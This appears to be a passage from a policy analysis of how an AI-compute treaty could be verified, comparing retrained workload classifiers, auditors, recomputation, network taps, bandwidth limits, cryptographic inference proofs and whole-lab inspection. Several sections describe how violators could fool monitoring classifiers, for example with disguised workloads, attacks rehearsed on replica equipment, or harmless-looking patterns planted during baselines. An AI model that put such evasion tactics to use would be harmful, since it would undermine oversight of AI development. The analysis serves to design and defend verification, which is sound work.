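Retraining adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels people have given to a set of records, marking each as permitted or forbidden. The reviewers' decisions on alarms are an obvious but poor source of these labels. In the running example, reviewers who upheld 1% of false alarms would report 10 false violations alongside 11 real ones, so nearly half of the violation labels would be wrong. The 5 real violations they dismissed would be labelled as permitted, and the 4 that the monitor missed would have no label. A monitor retrained on these decisions would mostly learn to reproduce them, including the mistakes.

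Scher and Thiergart propose that an inspector record baseline readings during temporary access to the operator's code, which would provide better labels. A classifier trained on these readings learns from the site it will monitor, while one trained elsewhere would face unfamiliar software, model designs and perhaps chips. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as highly feasible within two years. To protect the code, they suggest using a neutral party, or inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country.

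Human review can therefore supply labelled records for retraining the monitor, and witnessed baselines produce them far more efficiently than audits do. The example's 17,500 chips form about 137 groups, many of which would be running copies of the same model. If an inspector could establish what all the groups were doing for one week, the inspectorate would gain about 23,000 labelled records. By comparison, fifty auditors who spend 6 hours on each record label about 1,000 a month.

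Witnessed baselines contain only permitted work, so they should mainly reduce false alarms. To raise the detection rate, inspectors also have to stage well-disguised forbidden workloads. Telling a 90% detection rate from an 80% one with reasonable confidence takes about 200 staged workloads for each version of the monitor. A fall in false alarms would show up within a month of ordinary operation. However, a monitor that had stopped working would also raise fewer alarms, so the inspectorate should not approve an update on that evidence alone.

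Inspectors need a new baseline whenever an operator changes its models. Suppose a state keeps a million chips at ten sites, each site changes its main models every two months, and two inspectors need a week to take a new baseline. The work would take 120 inspector-weeks a year, or about three full-time inspectors. The staff cost is trivial, but the state would have to open its code to outsiders 60 times a year.

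A bigger change in how companies build AI could make the whole method obsolete. Scher and Thiergart warn that classifying workloads from outside measurements is closely tied to today's language models and training methods. They expect re-running declared work and having inspectors read code to adapt better to new models and methods.

Violators will adapt as well. Cankaya points out that a state can secretly test its attacks on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only those that work reliably. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected a disguise absent from its training data only 48–88% of the time, which suggests how much such testing could help violators. Suppose a retrained monitor detects 90% of violations for four months, until violators find a new disguise, and 60% after that. With one update a year, the average detection rate is 70%. With an update every four months, the rate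 stays at 90%, but only if each update includes examples of the disguise that violators are about to use or have just begun to use.

Someone has to discover that disguise first, because the monitor by definition will miss it. Counting the violations found therefore understates the value of random audits. When an auditor recognises a new disguise, engineers can use that example to build many more training examples, and the updated monitor may then catch every later use of the disguise.

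### Approving each update

Frequent updates are difficult if rival states must approve them. Cankaya would treat all software as untrusted unless its correctness can be proved mathematically or the state relying on it wrote it. A retrained classifier usually fails both tests for at least one side. The inspected state may suspect that an update contains code to steal its secrets, while the other states may distrust the data used to retrain the classifier. For example, an operator that knows when inspectors will record a baseline could add an odd but harmless pattern to its permitted work that week, then use the same pattern later to hide forbidden training.

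A state that examines an updated classifier closely enough to rule out a back door also obtains a copy it can use to practise evasion. Such scrutiny also takes time. The test-ban organisation needed 16 years to approve NET-VISA as the starting point for its analysts, even though earthquakes do not adapt to avoid detection.

To avoid this, each side could train its own classifier and run it on the same readings. The states would then have to jointly approve only the sensors, which change much less often. No government would have to trust a rival's labels or reveal how its own classifier works. Cankaya's design similarly separates collecting evidence from evaluating it, partly so that the checks can change without new hardware. However, the readings would have to reach the other side's software. Fast power readings can leak details of a model, so the host might insist that the software run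 on a sealed computer at its own site. When the two classifiers disagreed, inspectors would have to find out why.

### A better monitor or 50 more auditors

Suppose the states approve an update that raises the hypothetical monitor's detection rate from 80% to 90% and cuts its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.2%. It now marks 18 of the 20 violations and about 200 permitted records. Those 218 alarms take about 1,308 hours to review, which is work for 11 people instead of 51.

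The alternative is to keep the old monitor and hire 50 auditors to examine 1% of the unmarked records. The table compares the two options for violations that leave a single record and for a run that leaves 300. A violation counts as found if the monitor marks it or an auditor recognises it, and a disguise that fools the monitor is assumed to work for the whole run.

| Option | Alarm reviewers | Auditors | Single-record violations found, of 20 | Chance of finding a 300-record run |
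|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 51 | 0 | 16 | 80% |
| Old monitor with auditors | 51 | 50 | 16.03 | 98% |
| Retrained monitor | 11 | 0 | 18 | 90% |
| Retrained monitor, with 40 reviewers moved to auditing | 11 | 40 | 18.01 | 98% |

Retraining finds two more single-record violations a month, while 50 auditors find one more about every three years. For long runs, the auditors do better than retraining alone because they have 300 chances to draw a record from a run that the monitor has missed completely.

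The option in the last row is the most attractive because it matches the auditors' result on long runs with 51 people instead of 101. It needs fewer people because retraining frees 40 reviewers to do audits. If a disguise has a 30% chance of fooling every auditor who sees it, the two 98% figures fall to 93% with the old monitor and 96% with the retrained one.

These results assume an update that achieves both improvements, which nobody has demonstrated against a state trying to evade detection. The violations a better monitor misses will also tend to be the best hidden. If the 40 auditors recognised only 30% of those they examined, the chance of finding the long run would be 95%. Retraining would also leave a large state with many alarms to review. At the improved rates, a million chips would still need about 620 alarm reviewers, down from nearly 3,000.

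### Re-running a sample of the work

If the sensors record the same thing for a disguised run as for permitted work, the inspectorate needs a different kind of evidence, which it can get by re-running some of the declared work (recomputation). The operator has to save copies of the model at intervals and include them in its transcript of each job. The inspectorate picks a stretch of the job between two saved copies, runs it again in a data centre that both sides trust and checks that the result matches the second copy.

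Scher and Thiergart estimate that checking work by re-running samples of it on trusted chips needs one to five years of development. The re-runs would take a modest amount of computing power. A trusted site with 128 chips could re-run 1% of a 10^25-operation training run in about 23 days, and re-running 0.1% of everything a million chips do would take about 1,000 trusted chips.

Results do not always match exactly, even when nobody cheats. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that the results of ordinary AI arithmetic change with the software, the number of requests handled together and the order of the additions. When a model generates text, one changed word alters everything after it. The inspectorate therefore has to either accept small differences, which a cheat may exploit, or require software that always gives identical results.

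A match also shows only that the declared work is genuine. The chips may have done it faster than the operator claims and spent the rest of the time on something else. Baker and colleagues list two related research problems: estimating how efficiently a cluster could have run a job, and detecting code or data designed to fool a partial re-run. People would still have to guard the trusted data centre, check that its machines are the agreed ones and investigate mismatches.

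### Taps on the network cables

The network taps in Cankaya's design address part of this weakness, because they record the traffic between chips whether or not the operator declares the work behind it. When the verifier later checks a random sample, the operator has to explain that traffic too.

The design uses components that should already be on sale and fits existing data centres. Cankaya wants states to be able to install it within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. For a million chips at $50,000 each, 1% is $500 million. The time and cost figures are targets for a working draft, not measurements, and Cankaya describes its analysis of possible attacks as underdeveloped. Baker and colleagues think the strongest versions of network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

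The system still depends on people at the site. Guards or cameras must continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, how the taps are wired and what happens around the building. Sensors are used to detect suspicious radio signals and sounds. From time to time, inspectors check a random sample of seals and simple electronic parts, and establish who made each device.

Much of this work is guard duty, and guards are easier to find than people who can read training code. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so two posts at each of ten large sites would need 100. A state with a million chips would replace thousands of alarm reviewers with 100 guards and a smaller number of technicians.

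### Slower links between groups of chips

Limits on data links prevent one kind of violation instead of detecting it. Scher and Thiergart illustrate the idea with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, trained on groups of 128 H100 chips. Each group has to exchange a full set of gradients every 6.2 seconds. Answering users' requests requires only text to pass in and out, at no more than about 40,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second:

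training: 405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

text: 40,000 tokens × 17 bits per second ≈ 85 kilobytes per second

Training needs a data rate about 1.5 million times the rate needed for text. Scher and Thiergart allow for newer training methods that might need 10,000 times less communication, which would lower the training rate to 13.1 megabytes per second. They therefore suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which is enough for text but about 100 times too slow even for those methods.

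At such a speed, loading the Llama model onto the chips would take 75 days. The proposal solves this with a switch that occasionally opens a fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. Someone cheating could use those openings to exchange gradients, but would have to train for about 28,000 steps between exchanges. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite used at most 500. Nobody knows whether future methods would work with 28,000, so the schedule would need regular review.

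Scher and Thiergart expect the limits to be ready in under two years with little downside, apart from a possible ban on generating images and video at the limited sites. Inspectors would check the cables and the position of each switch, and cameras would watch between visits. The inspectors would also have to look for hidden transmitters, because a link as fast as a 5G phone connection could let a group join a distributed run. A metal enclosure around each group would block radio signals.

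The method would lose much of its value if developers began spending most of a training budget on having models write training data, because the limited links allow models to produce text.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could in principle verify a computation without anyone re-running it or seeing the model. Anthropic published the best-known prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. A company publishes a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can then attach a proof to a reply, and anyone with the fingerprint, the request and the reply can check that the fingerprinted model produced that reply to that request.

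Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that proving replies from a Meta model with 400 billion parameters took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a 1,024-token request was nearly 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. At 72 times the chip time, proving every reply from 1,000 chips would require 72,000 more chips. Proving one reply in 1,000, chosen at random afterwards, would add only about 7% to the total chip time.

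FlashProve proves much less than a treaty needs. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists limits that Anthropic acknowledges. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens and only "mixture of experts" models, which use part of the network for each token. It covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and picks words without randomness, so its replies may differ from those of the version customers normally use. It hides the weights but not the model's design, and the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Solberg adds that, by default, a proof checks only one token of the reply, and that a reply someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

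Most importantly, the proof covers only a reply. It doesn't show whether the same chips, or others in the building, were also training a model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) states this limit for a proposed successor, which would prove that a company holds a valid record of the computation, but not which chip performed it. The successor works with models as companies actually run them, but at its default settings a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

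Solberg's own system covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words, but takes 41 to 50 times as much computation as generating the reply. About 20,000 proofs would also leak the model's weights. Proofs of training are further from use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 41 to 59 seconds to prove one pass over 512 tokens for models with a little over a billion parameters. Frontier training involves trillions of tokens and much larger models, so such proofs could cover only a tiny sample of it.

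UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* says neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. If one deployed it, people would still have to count the chips and confirm that the published fingerprint belonged to an approved model. Experts would also have to check that the software matches the mathematics behind it, which Anthropic does not guarantee.

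### Inspecting the whole company

A treaty could also replace the monitor with people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary published in August, proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk through offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use, but could not change anything.

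The commentary argues that this needs no new technology because companies already keep records of experiments and computing jobs to manage their chips, and it says that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors would need only permission to read these records. They could start with the jobs that use the most computation and have AI agents search the rest. They could then check rules that can't be checked with power meters, such as a ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research on their own.

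Existing logs are probably accurate enough for this today, because companies depend on them for their own work. A treaty would give a state a reason to move a forbidden project to separate computers, which would leave the company's logs truthful but incomplete. AI Frontiers proposes looking for such projects with a chip count, satellite images and electricity data, so the logs suffice only if the chip count is accurate to well under one percent.

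Scale is a second difficulty. A company with 5,000 employees could produce 800,000 hours of screen recordings a month, and watching them all at normal speed would take nearly 6,700 inspectors, so the inspectors would depend heavily on AI search. The commentary suggests using the company's own AI agents or trusted outside ones, but using the company's own would let the inspected party supply the search tool. Starting with the largest jobs works better for finding big training runs, since a 10^25-operation run that occupies 10,000 chips for a month is hard to overlook, but it would do little to expose a forbidden use of a permitted model.

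AI Frontiers responds to the concern about trade secrets by arguing that rival states can steal them anyway. Employees change jobs and share discoveries on company message boards, insiders take bribes, and hackers break in. Inspection would therefore reveal little that a determined rival could not already get.

This underrates the difference between theft and access. A thief gets fragments, may get them late and risks being caught, while an inspector could read the current code every day. The country in the lead would give away more than it received. Scher and Thiergart suggest that in some futures a government may guard such code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers compares its plan to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads, but those inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build them. The secrets would be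 worth less while a treaty kept both sides from using them in a large run, but each side would keep what it had learned if the treaty collapsed.

The proposal's main advantage is that it can be put in place quickly. Baker and colleagues also find that measures based on people need relatively little preparation, though they say it is unclear how effective interviews and whistleblower programmes are. AI Frontiers presents inspection as a way to gain years to develop better technology. In a crisis, two governments might accept losing secrets for that long, especially if their companies were close to equal.

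### The options side by side

The table shows the options for a state with a million declared chips. Staff numbers come from the running example, and the delays are those expected if the state cooperates.

| Option | Gap it closes | Cost | Delay | Access required | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More alarm reviewers | None; they sort out false alarms | Nearly 3,000 people in total | Years to recruit | Job logs, some code | Reviewers dismiss real violations |
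| Random auditors | Long runs that the monitor misses | 22 people, or 156 if they share 90% of its misses | Months | Job logs, some code | A disguise fools people too, or runs get smaller |
| Retraining | Disguises that the sensors can register | About 3 inspectors for baselines, plus staged tests; alarm reviewers fall to about 620 | Up to 2 years, then every few months | Temporary code access | Violators adapt faster than states approve updates |
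| Recomputation | False declarations | About 1,000 trusted chips to re-run 0.1% | 1–5 years | Code and data, inside a trusted data centre | Hidden work fits beside the declared work |
| Network taps | Undeclared work that crosses a tapped cable | Target below 10% of hardware cost | Weeks or months once a tested design exists | Cables and building; data stays on site | Tampering, or traffic that avoids the taps |
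| Data-link limits | Large runs spread over many groups of chips | Small, but may rule out images and video | Under 2 years | Cables and building, no code | New training methods need less communication |
| Cryptographic proofs | Substitution of one model for another | About 72 times normal chip time per proved reply | Unknown | Published fingerprint of the model | Other work on the chips goes unproved |
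| Whole-Lab Inspection | Split runs, and rules that depend on purpose | No published estimate | Shortest, once states agree | Nearly everything in the company | Work outside the logs, or loss of secrets |
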